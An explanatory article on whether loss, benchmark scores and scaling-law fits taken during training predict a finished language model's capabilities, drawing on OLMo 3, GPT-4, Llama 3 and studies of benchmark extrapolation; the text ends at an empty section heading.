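# Do scores taken during training predict what a finished language model can do?

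## What is measured during training, and what it is meant to predict

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Its abilities depend on its weights, billions of numbers that start out random and that training gradually adjusts. Training a big model takes weeks or months, and few teams can afford to do it twice, so developers monitor the partly trained model to predict how the finished one will perform. They use three kinds of evidence: the loss, which measures how well the model predicts text; scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions; and changes in the kinds of mistakes the model makes. How well each of these predicts final capability, meaning what the model can do once all its training is over, is still disputed.

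### From random weights to a finished model

The Allen Institute for AI released the data, saved weights and scores for every stage of its open model OLMo 3, which makes the model convenient to follow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two sizes of the model, the larger with 32 billion parameters (another word for weights).

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the compute. The 32B model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text, in batches of about 8 million tokens. After each batch, the training program adjusts the weights to make that batch's correct next tokens more probable. The size of the adjustment depends on a setting called the learning rate, which rose to a peak of 6 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve to about a tenth of that.

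The next stage, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text, with a lot of mathematics, code and worked answers, while the learning rate fell toward zero. Developers call this final lowering of the learning rate "annealing". The team ran this stage twice with different seeds and averaged the two sets of weights. It then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text it can handle from 8,192 tokens to 65,536, which completed the base model.

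Post-training took about nine days, compared with 47 days for everything before it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example answers, which here included long written-out reasoning. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts problems, and a checking program rewards successful attempts. The team later ran the RL for another 21 days to produce version 3.1.

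The average scores that Ettinger and colleagues give for the 32B base model show how unevenly ability arrives:

| After | Mathematics | Code | Science multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 48.4 | 29.8 | 72.3 |
| Midtraining | 69.7 | 39.7 | 75.6 |
| Long-context extension | 61.4 | 39.7 | 74.3 |

Midtraining raised the mathematics score by 21 points using less than 4 per cent as many tokens as pretraining, and the next stage lowered it by eight. Post-training also had uneven effects. The model's score on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 66.2 after SFT to 78.1 at the end of the extended RL, while its score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 33.1 to 30.9. The scores of the predecessor model, OLMo 2, also changed abruptly between stages. On the benchmark of how-to instructions in *How2Everything* (2026), its 7B version rose from 0.09 early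 in pretraining to 10.43 at the end, then to 22.29 after midtraining and 27.36 after post-training, a final score that extrapolating the pretraining curve would not have predicted.

The training program saves checkpoints throughout a run, which are copies of the model's weights at a given step. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) uses a public pretraining run with 154 checkpoints, closely spaced near the start and then 1,000 steps apart. Later training stages can require more frequent checkpoints. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) uses OLMo 2 runs with checkpoints every 1,000 updates for midtraining and SFT, every 500 for DPO and every 200 for RL.

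Checkpoints from the middle of pretraining are hard to test because the learning rate is still high. The weights fluctuate, and the model does worse than it would if the learning rate were lowered from that point. Ettinger and colleagues note that developers can train a copy of a 7B checkpoint further, lowering the learning rate to zero, before testing it. This takes too much compute at 32B, so the team instead averaged four checkpoints taken 1,000 steps apart. Another approach is to give each checkpoint the same short course of SFT and test the result. The developers of ZGCM-1, an open model for mathematics and search, used this approach. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 rose from 35.83 per cent at the end of pretraining to 74.12 per cent at the end of midtraining. However, the last checkpoint had three passes over the SFT data and the earlier ones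 had two, which may have raised its score.

### Loss and perplexity

Loss is the quantity that pretraining pushes down. To measure it, developers take held-out text, which the model has not trained on, and record the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Over T tokens, the loss is the average negative logarithm:

L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

Suppose a model predicts two tokens, giving the right one a probability of 0.5 the first time and 0.25 the second. The negative logarithms are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 1.04. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here 2.83, which means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing evenly among 2.83 tokens. If a later checkpoint gives the same two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the loss drops to 0.71. This drop is the simplest sign of improvement during training,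 but it doesn't identify which ability has improved.

Models split text into tokens differently, so their losses per token can't be compared directly. A common remedy is to measure the total loss in bits, using base-2 logarithms, and divide it by the length of the text in bytes. The two tokens in the example have losses of one bit and two bits. If together they cover six bytes, the result is 0.5 bits per byte.

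*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding to link better next-word prediction to greater capability. The finding is that models with equal pretraining loss have equal capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or how they split text into tokens, as long as the pretraining data are the same. That condition is a major restriction, since midtraining, for example, is meant to change the data.

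### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

In a multiple-choice test, the marking program either reads the option the model names or takes the option the model gives the highest probability. With four options, guessing scores 25 per cent on average, which is called the chance level. Exact match gives a point only if the whole answer is right, so for 17 × 24, 408 scores one and 409 scores zero. Guessing scores almost nothing under exact match. For code, developers often report pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, pass@1 would be 20 per cent and pass@10 would be 89 per cent, so a pass@k figure can't be interpreted without knowing k.

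A score can also change for reasons unrelated to ability. When Ettinger and colleagues put special chat-formatting tokens into the midtraining data, the resulting model scattered those tokens through its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. When they wrote the same template in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The model could probably still do the arithmetic, but the grading program could no longer find its answers.

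Small models often do no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, so two models of different ability can get the same score. An ability that is absent in smaller or less trained models but appears in larger or more trained ones is called an emergent ability. These abilities often appear abruptly, and researchers dispute whether the abruptness comes from the model or from the scoring method. For small experiments, the OLMo team switched to a continuous metric, the bits per byte of the correct answer, which can improve long before the model gets a question right. They dropped some yes-or-no benchmarks because they found that models mostly switched between always giving the more common answer and always giving the less common one.

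Scores also vary when the same evaluation is repeated. The team ran each evaluation three times on each of 14 models and found an average standard deviation of about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.2 on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Their own 32B model gained half a point on GPQA between DPO and the first round of RL, which is well within that variation.

### Changes in the kind of mistake

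Two checkpoints can get the same score and fail in different ways. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts built to expose the difference. One prompt lists three solved additions and subtractions whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that does the subtraction gives 8, while one that continues the pattern gives 4. Exact match would treat 4 and 7 as equally wrong, but the 4 is evidence of copying. An average over many benchmarks can hide a qualitative change like a switch from 8 to 4 between checkpoints.

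Developers also read the model's outputs. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on the training of the 30-billion-parameter model 801-30B-A3B, describes a trial model that was asked for a dinner recommendation but switched to a multiple-choice question about whether a sentence made sense, then solved it. The team traced this behavior to poorly filtered synthetic questions in the training data. Such observations help developers find faults, but it is much less clear whether they predict anything about the finished model, because developers can usually repair the faults they find.

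### From small to large, and from early to late

People who talk of predicting capability may mean either of two quite different exercises. One uses a set of small, finished training runs to predict a large run that has perhaps not begun. The usual tool is a scaling law, a formula with constants fitted to the small runs. In the form that Lourie and colleagues use, with the letters changed to more familiar ones, it is

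L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large both became. If α and β were both 0.3, then ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens would halve the part of the loss above E, at about a hundred times the compute.

The other kind of prediction uses a run's earlier checkpoints to predict its later ones. For example, *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes probes, small add-on predictors of benchmark performance, that are trained on an early checkpoint and then applied to later ones. On OLMo 3, a probe trained at step 200,000 still scored about 0.75 at the last checkpoint, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An alternative design, which adjusts the model's own weight matrices, fell from 0.67 to 0.56 as those matrices changed.

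Charts of both exercises tend to show training compute on the horizontal axis, which makes them easy to confuse. But a 32B checkpoint a fifth of the way through its run can't stand in for a smaller finished model, because its learning rate is still high. It also comes from a single run, so its results depend partly on chance. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny models with identical settings and different random seeds, and the ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared anywhere between step 5,650 and step 7,400. A formula that takes only the settings as input would predict the same step for all 30.

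Either kind of forecast leaves out post-training if it stops at the end of pretraining. Post-training can change which of two checkpoints ranks higher, as it did for 801-30B-A3B.

### How to judge a forecast

The natural way to test a forecast of a quantity is to fit the formula on small runs and measure its error on larger runs kept out of the fit. Lourie and colleagues fitted theirs on models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it at 268 million. Lowering the learning rate properly at the end of each small run cut the mean squared error by 98 per cent, which reduces the typical error to about a seventh of its previous size. Tuning mattered even more. They found no scaling law when they used only four combinations of training settings at each size, but an accurate one when they used 256. A bad extrapolation may therefore reflect poorly set up small runs rather than unpredictability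 in the large one.

Often the level is beside the point and the order is what counts. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, compares two orderings of the same n items. With no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If a forecast puts four checkpoints in the right order except for swapping the top two, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) applies the measure to recipes for training data, using models of 280 million parameters to rank mixtures for models of 510 million. The ranking improved as the researchers tried more mixtures on the small models, though little beyond 25. The weakness of ρ is that it ignores distance. A forecast that is 20 points too low for every checkpoint still scores a perfect 1.

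Rank correlation also ignores how early a prediction comes, so a rule can order the runs nearly perfectly just by detecting the ability as it appears. Howe therefore insists on reporting warning time, the number of steps between the alarm and the event, along with the rate of false alarms on runs where the ability never appears. In his 30 models, a rule based on the training loss and a rule based on an internal component that forms before the ability both ordered the runs by when the ability would appear with ρ = 0.977. The loss rule gave a median of 50 steps' warning, while the component rule gave 975.

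### Who needs a forecast

Teams need a prediction to decide whether to continue a run. The 801-30B-A3B team had the resources for only one full-length run, which would take hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. It first ran two pilots, stopping them at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. *No Second Run* gives mean scores at the 1-trillion mark of 47.78 for the first pilot, 51.96 for the second and 56.83 for the main run, so the team could see that its revised recipe was ahead with more than 10 trillion tokens still to go. Teams can also face the decision before a run starts. In August 2026 OpenAI said its largest planned RL run was on hold while it carried out training and evaluation at smaller scale, according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*.

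A team choosing among checkpoints or unfinished runs mainly needs to rank them correctly, and current scores are sometimes good enough for that. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026), a study of image classifiers, found that current accuracy was enough to pick a nearly optimal model to keep in populations of simple networks. In more mixed populations, current accuracy was misleading, and ranking by predicted final accuracy cut the average shortfall of the best model kept from 0.064 to 0.0017. Most of that gain came from using the learning curve alone.

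Safety testers benefit most from early warning, because a test can detect a dangerous ability only once the model has it. With a forecast, a laboratory could tighten its safeguards or stop the training run before the ability appears. Howe presents his work as a step toward such forecasts, but he can forecast only abilities whose internal precursors researchers already know, and only in models far smaller than those a laboratory would worry about.

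## GPT-4: final loss and a coding score forecast from small models

The best-known forecasts of a large model from small ones are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company made them because extensive tuning isn't feasible on a run as large as GPT-4's, so engineers have to tune small models and hope that the large one behaves the same way. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss and its results on a set of coding problems, which were harder to predict.

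### The loss forecast

OpenAI measured loss on its own internal codebase, which was not in the training data. It trained a series of small models by the same methods as GPT-4, recorded the final loss of each, and fitted this formula:

L(C) = aC^b + c

In OpenAI's chart, C is the training compute as a multiple of GPT-4's, so C = 1 for GPT-4. The exponent b is negative, so C^b shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and a scales the rest of the loss. Since C = 1 for GPT-4, a equals the part of GPT-4's loss that more compute could still remove. The law resembles the one in the previous section, with c in place of E and compute alone in place of parameters and tokens.

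OpenAI did not publish the fitted constants, but invented ones show how the formula behaves. Let a = 0.4, b = −0.1 and c = 0.8. A model with a hundred-millionth of the full compute has a loss of 3.32, one with a ten-thousandth has a loss of 1.80, and the full run reaches 1.20. The first ten-thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 1.52 and the second by only 0.60, because less of the loss remains above the floor, c. A pure power law fitted to the two small models, without c, gives a forecast of 0.98 for the full run, which is much too low. The forecast therefore depends heavily on c, even though the small models' losses are still far above it.

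In theory, c is the text's entropy, or inherent unpredictability. For example, a programmer might name a variable "total" or "sum", and often nothing earlier in the file determines which. A model's loss is this entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The divergence is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains that the loss therefore falls toward the entropy as training succeeds.

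OpenAI took the constant from *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), which interprets it as an estimate of the entropy, given some assumptions about infinite data and compute. But a good fit doesn't prove that interpretation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a different kind of network that could, if large enough, reproduce its input perfectly. The researchers therefore expected no floor, yet their curve fitted substantially worse without a constant.

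The largest of the small models used about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training began, without using any partial results from that run. The actual final loss was a little over 1 bit per word, which falls on the fitted curve in the chart. OpenAI calls the prediction highly accurate but doesn't give a figure for the error.

### From loss to working programs

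A loss of about 1 bit per word doesn't tell anyone which programs the model can write. For that OpenAI turned to HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems in Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work, and the usual score is the average pass rate. OpenAI instead took the logarithm of each pass rate before averaging, and found an approximate power law:

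−(mean of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Here α and k are positive constants fitted to the small models. The formula has no floor above zero, because a model that always succeeds has a pass rate of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

Taking logarithms of pass rates makes progress on hard problems visible. Suppose a small model passes one problem 50 per cent of the time and another 0.1 per cent of the time, while a larger model passes them 50 per cent and 1 per cent of the time. The average pass rate rises only from 25.05 to 25.5 per cent, but the mean negative logarithm drops from 3.80 to 2.65. Plain accuracy can stay nearly flat over a long range of compute and then climb steeply, so small models in the flat range give a forecaster almost nothing to extrapolate from.

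Nobody can convert the forecast back into an ordinary score, because models with the same mean negative logarithm of the pass rate can have different average pass rates. A model that passes every problem half the time has a mean negative logarithm of 0.69 and an average pass rate of 50 per cent. A model that always passes half the problems and passes the rest a quarter of the time also has a mean negative logarithm of 0.69, but its average pass rate is 62.5 per cent. GPT-4's base model scored 67.0 per cent on HumanEval, against 48.1 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI published no forecast of GPT-4's score.

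Zero has no logarithm, so the method also requires every model in the fit to solve every problem at least once. Measuring a low pass rate takes many attempts. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries on average, it will fail all of 1,000 tries about 90% of the time. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It then registered its predictions before training finished, using only information from before the run. The small models were trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

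The published chart covers the third-easiest group, which has 23 problems, and GPT-4 again falls on the line. According to OpenAI, the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. OpenAI does not explain why, but one possible reason is that the logarithmic measure magnifies small differences between pass rates close to 1. If the forecast were 99 per cent and the result 95, the pass rate would be off by only four points, but the mean negative logarithm would be about five times the predicted value. OpenAI also notes that performance on an individual problem occasionally gets worse with scale.

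The 15 omitted problems matter more than the missed prediction because they are the part of the benchmark closest to an ability that small models lack, which is what a safety tester would most want to know about in advance. OpenAI's method can predict how fast a model will improve at something that smaller models already do occasionally, but it can't predict the first success.

### A trend that reversed

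OpenAI also included a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example of a capability that was hard to predict. The task was one of the winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a test of whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking, given its expected value. The prompt first gives several solved examples, in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. It then asks about a bet whose outcome doesn't match its expected value. For instance, someone takes a bet with an 80 per cent chance of winning $50 and a 20 per cent chance of losing $10, and loses. The bet was worth $38 on average, so the right answer is yes. A model that has learned from the examples to answer "no" whenever the bettor loses will get it wrong.

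Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell as OpenAI's earlier models got bigger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending the earlier line would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. OpenAI had not registered a prediction for this task, and the earlier models were not a matched series of small runs, so this isn't a failed forecast in the same sense as the one for the easiest coding problems. Other tasks have shown similar reversals. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the contest's eleven tasks rose again in large enough models. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) also reports the opposite pattern, in which performance improves with size and then declines.

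A benchmark's average can rise smoothly with model size even when larger models do worse on some of its problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compared models of different sizes within several families, including Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on 3.9 per cent of the problems in the science and mathematics part of MMLU, and on 11.3 per cent in BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no reading questions. A forecast of the average can still be accurate if the improving problems outnumber the worsening ones by enough, but a forecast for any single problem is much riskier.

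### Meta's forecast in two steps

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an attempt to predict plain accuracy, which OpenAI's measure avoided. Meta tried to predict how accurately Llama 3 405B would answer ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions at school level. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps developers count to measure compute).

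Meta trained small models with between 40 million and 16 billion parameters, on budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOPs. At each budget it tried several sizes and fitted a parabola to their losses to find the best size. It then made the forecast as follows:

1. For the best models, Meta related compute to the loss on the correct answers, meaning the normalised negative log probability that a model gave to the right option. It fitted a straight line, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and extended it to the full run.
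2. Meta then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into accuracy, and read off the accuracy at the predicted loss.

Forecasts go through the loss because accuracy also depends on the wrong options. If the probability of the right option rises from 2 to 4 per cent while that of a wrong one rises from 1 to 5, the model now picks the wrong one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect on ARC Challenge. For about 90 per cent of the questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. When they divided the right option's probability by the total for all the listed options, only 40 per cent of the questions had a correlation that high. Marking answers as right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

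The first step extrapolated a long way, since the full run used 3,800 times the compute of the largest small model. For the second step, Meta also fitted the S-curve to the older Llama 2 models, which were much closer to the target. Llama 3 405B used almost 50 times as much compute as the largest of them. A developer without a previous generation of large models could not have copied this step. But Llama 2 had different training data and a different way of splitting text into tokens, so the fact that the curve still worked is a good sign for the method.

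Meta says the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final result, and provides a chart but no error figure. Similar curves have since become common. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits a power law to a transformed version of accuracy on ARC and several other benchmarks, and the resulting curve has nearly the same shape.

### How an error grows between the steps

Small errors in the first step can become large ones in the second. Take an invented S-curve for a four-option test, where L is the loss on the correct answers:

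accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(10(L − 0.8)))

The 0.25 is the chance level, and accuracy rises fastest around a loss of 0.8. Now suppose the line in the first step falls too slowly, by 0.011 for every tenfold increase in compute. Over a factor of 3,800, which is 3.6 tenfold steps, the predicted loss ends up 0.04 too high. What this does to the predicted accuracy depends on where the model lands on the curve:

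| True loss | Predicted loss | True accuracy | Predicted accuracy | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 1.24 | 26.3% | 25.9% | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 62.5% | 55.1% | 7.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.54 | 96.4% | 94.8% | 1.6 |

In the middle of the curve relating loss to accuracy, a 5 per cent error in the loss becomes a 12 per cent error in accuracy. Near the top, the curve flattens, so most of the error in the loss doesn't carry over to accuracy. Meta's successful forecast is less impressive for this reason, because Llama 3 405B finished high on ARC Challenge, with 96.9 per cent after post-training. A benchmark on which the model ended up around 60 per cent would have been a harder test of the method.

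In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple compared the two-step method with a direct fit from compute to accuracy. They fitted both to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and tested them on runs up to 6.7 times larger. Averaged over the benchmarks, the two-step method with an S-curve was off by 4.7 percentage points and the direct fit by 1.5. They attribute the two-step method's larger error to errors in the first step that grow in the second. Their direct formula is close to OpenAI's, except that it takes the logarithm of the average score, whereas OpenAI averaged the logarithms. Meta extrapolated much further, by a factor of 3,800, and the comparison doesn't show which method would do better over that range.

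### How much the successes prove

The GPT-4 and Llama 3 forecasts are evidence that some results of a large run are predictable, but they are a small and favourable sample. The developers chose the tests and reported the results themselves. Meta published one benchmark, while OpenAI published a chart for 23 coding problems and a sentence about the rest. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, so outsiders can't repeat the fit. OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions early, which guards against adjusting the curve to match the answer, but it published them only alongside the results. Measuring how often such forecasts work would require tests over many tasks.

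OpenAI had also worked to make GPT-4 predictable. Its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, describes two years spent rebuilding the company's training systems, with GPT-3.5 as a test run that exposed bugs. GPT-4 was then the first large model whose training performance the company could accurately predict.

A fitted curve applies only to larger models built with the same training recipe. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second series of models on C4, a collection of web text, scores on general questions still followed smooth curves, but the models did no better than chance on code and mathematics. A developer who changes the data between the small runs and the large one may therefore be unable to rely on the forecast.

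Both forecasts also cover only the base model, before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people prefer. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI used, RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average score, which went from 73.7 to 74.0 per cent. Scores on individual exams changed much more. Chemistry rose from 58.3 to 71.7 per cent, while SAT mathematics fell from 91.4 to 86.2 per cent. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it improved greatly after RLHF. Even a perfect forecast of the base model's TruthfulQA score would therefore have been far too low for the model OpenAI released.

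## Extrapolating benchmark accuracy: how often it works

Studies of many tasks are a better guide than the GPT-4 and Llama 3 forecasts to how often benchmark scores are predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined 46 tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that accuracy closely followed a simple formula on only 18 (39 per cent). Other researchers report forecasts that miss by about two percentage points on average. Both results can be right, because the studies differ in which tasks they cover, how far they extrapolate and how they define success.

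### A close fit on 18 tasks out of 46

The scores came from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, who trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three public datasets. They proposed a formula that links a model's loss L to its error rate:

error = ε − ke^(−γL)

Forecasters find the constants ε, k and γ by fitting the formula to real models, and ε should be close to the error rate of guessing. In an invented example, a four-option test has ε = 0.75, k = 3 and γ = 1. A model with a loss of 3.0 then gets 40 per cent of the questions right, rising to 50 per cent at a loss of 2.5 and 66 per cent at 2.0. Accuracy rises faster as loss falls, but plotted against e^(−γL) it forms a straight line, which a forecaster can extend.

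Lourie, Hu and Cho looked at whether each task's results fell near such a line, without setting a numerical cut-off, and sorted the curves by shape. The results of 28 tasks did not fall near a line. On some of these, accuracy got worse as the loss improved (inverse scaling) or changed direction (nonmonotonic scaling). On others, it improved with a lot of scatter or showed no trend. On the rest, accuracy stayed flat and then rose steeply in an S-shape, which the paper calls breakthrough scaling.

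Lourie, Hu and Cho based the 39 per cent figure on how closely a line fits a set of finished models. They didn't hold out the larger models and try to predict their scores from the smaller ones, so the figure isn't a success rate for forecasts, though it is often read as one. They also counted S-shaped curves as failures, although Meta used one to forecast Llama 3's score on ARC Challenge. Even the largest of the 104 models was small by current standards, so some tasks may have looked flat or noisy only because none of the models had learned them yet.

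Gadre and colleagues got a much better result from the same models by forecasting an average. They picked the 17 of 46 tasks on which a 154-million-parameter model already scored 10 points above chance. Using models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, they predicted a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error on those tasks to within one percentage point, with a twentieth of the compute. They also warn that individual tasks can be hard to predict. One task's unexpected rise can cancel another's unexpected fall in an average, so forecasting the average is useful for comparing training recipes but not for predicting a particular ability.

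The trend for a task can also depend on how researchers run the test. Ten of the tasks also appear in DataDecide, a public collection of small models trained on 25 different datasets. Lourie, Hu and Cho took 200 checkpoints from it, measured their loss on the same text as for Gadre's models, and compared the curves. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean scaling law in DataDecide's. Both projects had trained models on C4, a collection of web text, but they used different architectures and prompts, and Gadre's version of the test had fewer answer options. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences altered the trend.

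Two other tasks show that an irregular curve can come from the experiment rather than the models. On BoolQ, the DataDecide checkpoints showed no trend because their losses were too close together, but a trend appeared in Gadre's wider range of losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho left SocialIQA out of their analysis because the testing software came with an incorrect answer key.

### How a wrong option can hide progress

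Schaeffer and colleagues trace some of the irregularity in multiple-choice tests to the wrong options, whose probabilities also affect the mark. In this invented example, four models of increasing size answer a question whose right answer is A:

| Model | A (right) | B | C | D | A's share of the total | Loss on A | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 2% | 3% | 1% | 2% | 25% | 3.91 | 0 |
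| Small | 6% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 30% | 2.81 | 0 |
| Medium | 18% | 20% | 4% | 3% | 40% | 1.71 | 0 |
| Large | 54% | 27% | 5% | 4% | 60% | 0.62 | 1 |

Each model assigns the right answer, A, three times the probability that the previous model did, so the loss on A falls by 1.10 each time. The first three models still score zero because B, a wrong answer, also becomes more probable. If B had stayed at 3 per cent, the second model would already have answered correctly. Someone who knew only the probabilities of A could forecast the loss very well but could not predict when the score would change.

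Giving partial credit doesn't necessarily solve this. The Brier score does so by adding up the squared differences between each option's share and its target, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. In the example, where A is correct, the score improves at every step, from 0.78 to 0.26 (lower is better). But Schaeffer and colleagues found that on real benchmarks the Brier score was no easier to predict from compute than the correct option's share, since both depend on the wrong options. A forecaster would also need to predict the wrong options' shares, which the researchers suggest may be possible.

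This explanation can't account for irregular results on tests where the model writes its own answer, such as GSM8K. It also concerns single questions, while a benchmark has hundreds or thousands. If some marks change earlier than expected and others later, the overall accuracy can still rise smoothly.

### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

Krajewski and colleagues rely on that smoothness. Their direct method, which beat the two-step method in the previous section, first rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1:

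Q = (accuracy − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

They then fit −log Q = A/C^α, where C is training compute and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Suppose a model scores 40 per cent on a four-option test, and another with ten times the compute scores 55 per cent. Their values of Q are 0.2 and 0.4, and the negative logarithms are 1.61 and 0.92, a drop of 43 per cent. If each further tenfold increase in compute brings the same proportional drop, the next two models will score 70 and 81 per cent. The gains are 15 points, then 15, then 11, so the formula allows for slower progress near the top of the scale.

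The researchers trained models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. They excluded small runs that scored less than five points above chance from the fit because those results were too noisy. The average error on the larger runs was 1.5 points in the comparison with the two-step method, but 2.0 points in a separate breakdown of 12 benchmarks. In that breakdown, it ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K.

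They also tried a more flexible formula whose slope can change partway along the curve. It fitted the smaller runs better than the simple formula, with an R² of 0.993 against 0.986 (1 is a perfect fit), but its forecasts were worse, missing by 2.0 points instead of 1.5. A close fit is therefore weak evidence of a good forecast, which is another reason not to treat the 39 per cent figure as a success rate.

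The direct formula has conditions of its own. Krajewski and colleagues found that it extrapolates reliably only once the runs in the fit have passed a certain amount of compute, and that this amount differs from task to task. The basic version also assumes a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, which was 20 in these experiments. A longer version has separate terms for parameters and tokens:

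−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

Its average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, which included models trained on 160 tokens per parameter.

### Grouping questions by difficulty

A single formula for a whole benchmark also assumes that its questions get easier at the same rate. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, drop this assumption. Working at ByteDance, they trained eight models with between 122 million and 12 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a 70-billion-parameter model. Their method has four steps:

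1. Each small model answers every question 100 times, which gives a list of pass rates per question, from the smallest model to the largest.
2. A program groups questions with similar lists, keeping at least 10 in each group. It sets aside questions that no small model ever solved.
3. The researchers fit a curve to each group and keep the groups whose accuracy rises clearly with compute.
4. They add up the forecasts for those groups and convert the result into a score for the full benchmark.

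The curve in the third step is

accuracy = g + (1 − g)e^(−aC^(−b) − c)

where g is the chance level and the other letters are constants. The constant c puts a ceiling on the score, which makes sense for benchmarks with ambiguous questions. If g is 0 and c is 0.1, for instance, accuracy can never exceed 90 per cent, however much compute the model uses.

Grouping the questions helps because this curve comes from a formula for the average loss. The same average loss can correspond to different accuracies when some questions are much harder than others, as with OpenAI's average of logarithms. These accuracies differ less when the questions in a group are about equally hard.

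Xu and colleagues report an average error of 1.55 points over eight benchmarks, with the largest error, 2.68 points, on GSM8K. Predicting accuracy by way of the loss gave an average error of 5.29 points, and fitting a single curve directly to compute gave 3.10. However, the fourth step used the scores of Qwen2-72B, another developer's finished model of almost the same size as the target. A laboratory training the largest model yet wouldn't have such a reference. Without Qwen2-72B, the average error rose to 2.65 points, less than half a point better than the single curve. Including it reduced the error most on AGIEval, a broad set of exam questions (from 4.98 points to 1.64), and almost as much on MATH, a set of competition problems (from 3.99 to 0.79).

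The test was also less strict than a forecast made in advance. The researchers compared five ways of grouping questions on the same 70-billion-parameter model, and the 1.55-point error came from the best one. The others missed by at least 2.5 points on average. The researchers say they kept the large model's results out of the grouping, but an appendix describes a list of nine pass rates for each question, and there were only eight small models.

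The share of a benchmark that the method can forecast directly varies widely. The groups that passed the third step contained 94 per cent of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but only 53 per cent of those in BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. To account for the remaining questions, the method assumes that the relationship between scores on the predictable questions and scores on the whole benchmark stays the same in a larger model. As with the 15 HumanEval problems that OpenAI omitted, the small models' results don't show when a larger model will first solve a question that they always fail.

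### Forecasting from the start of the same run

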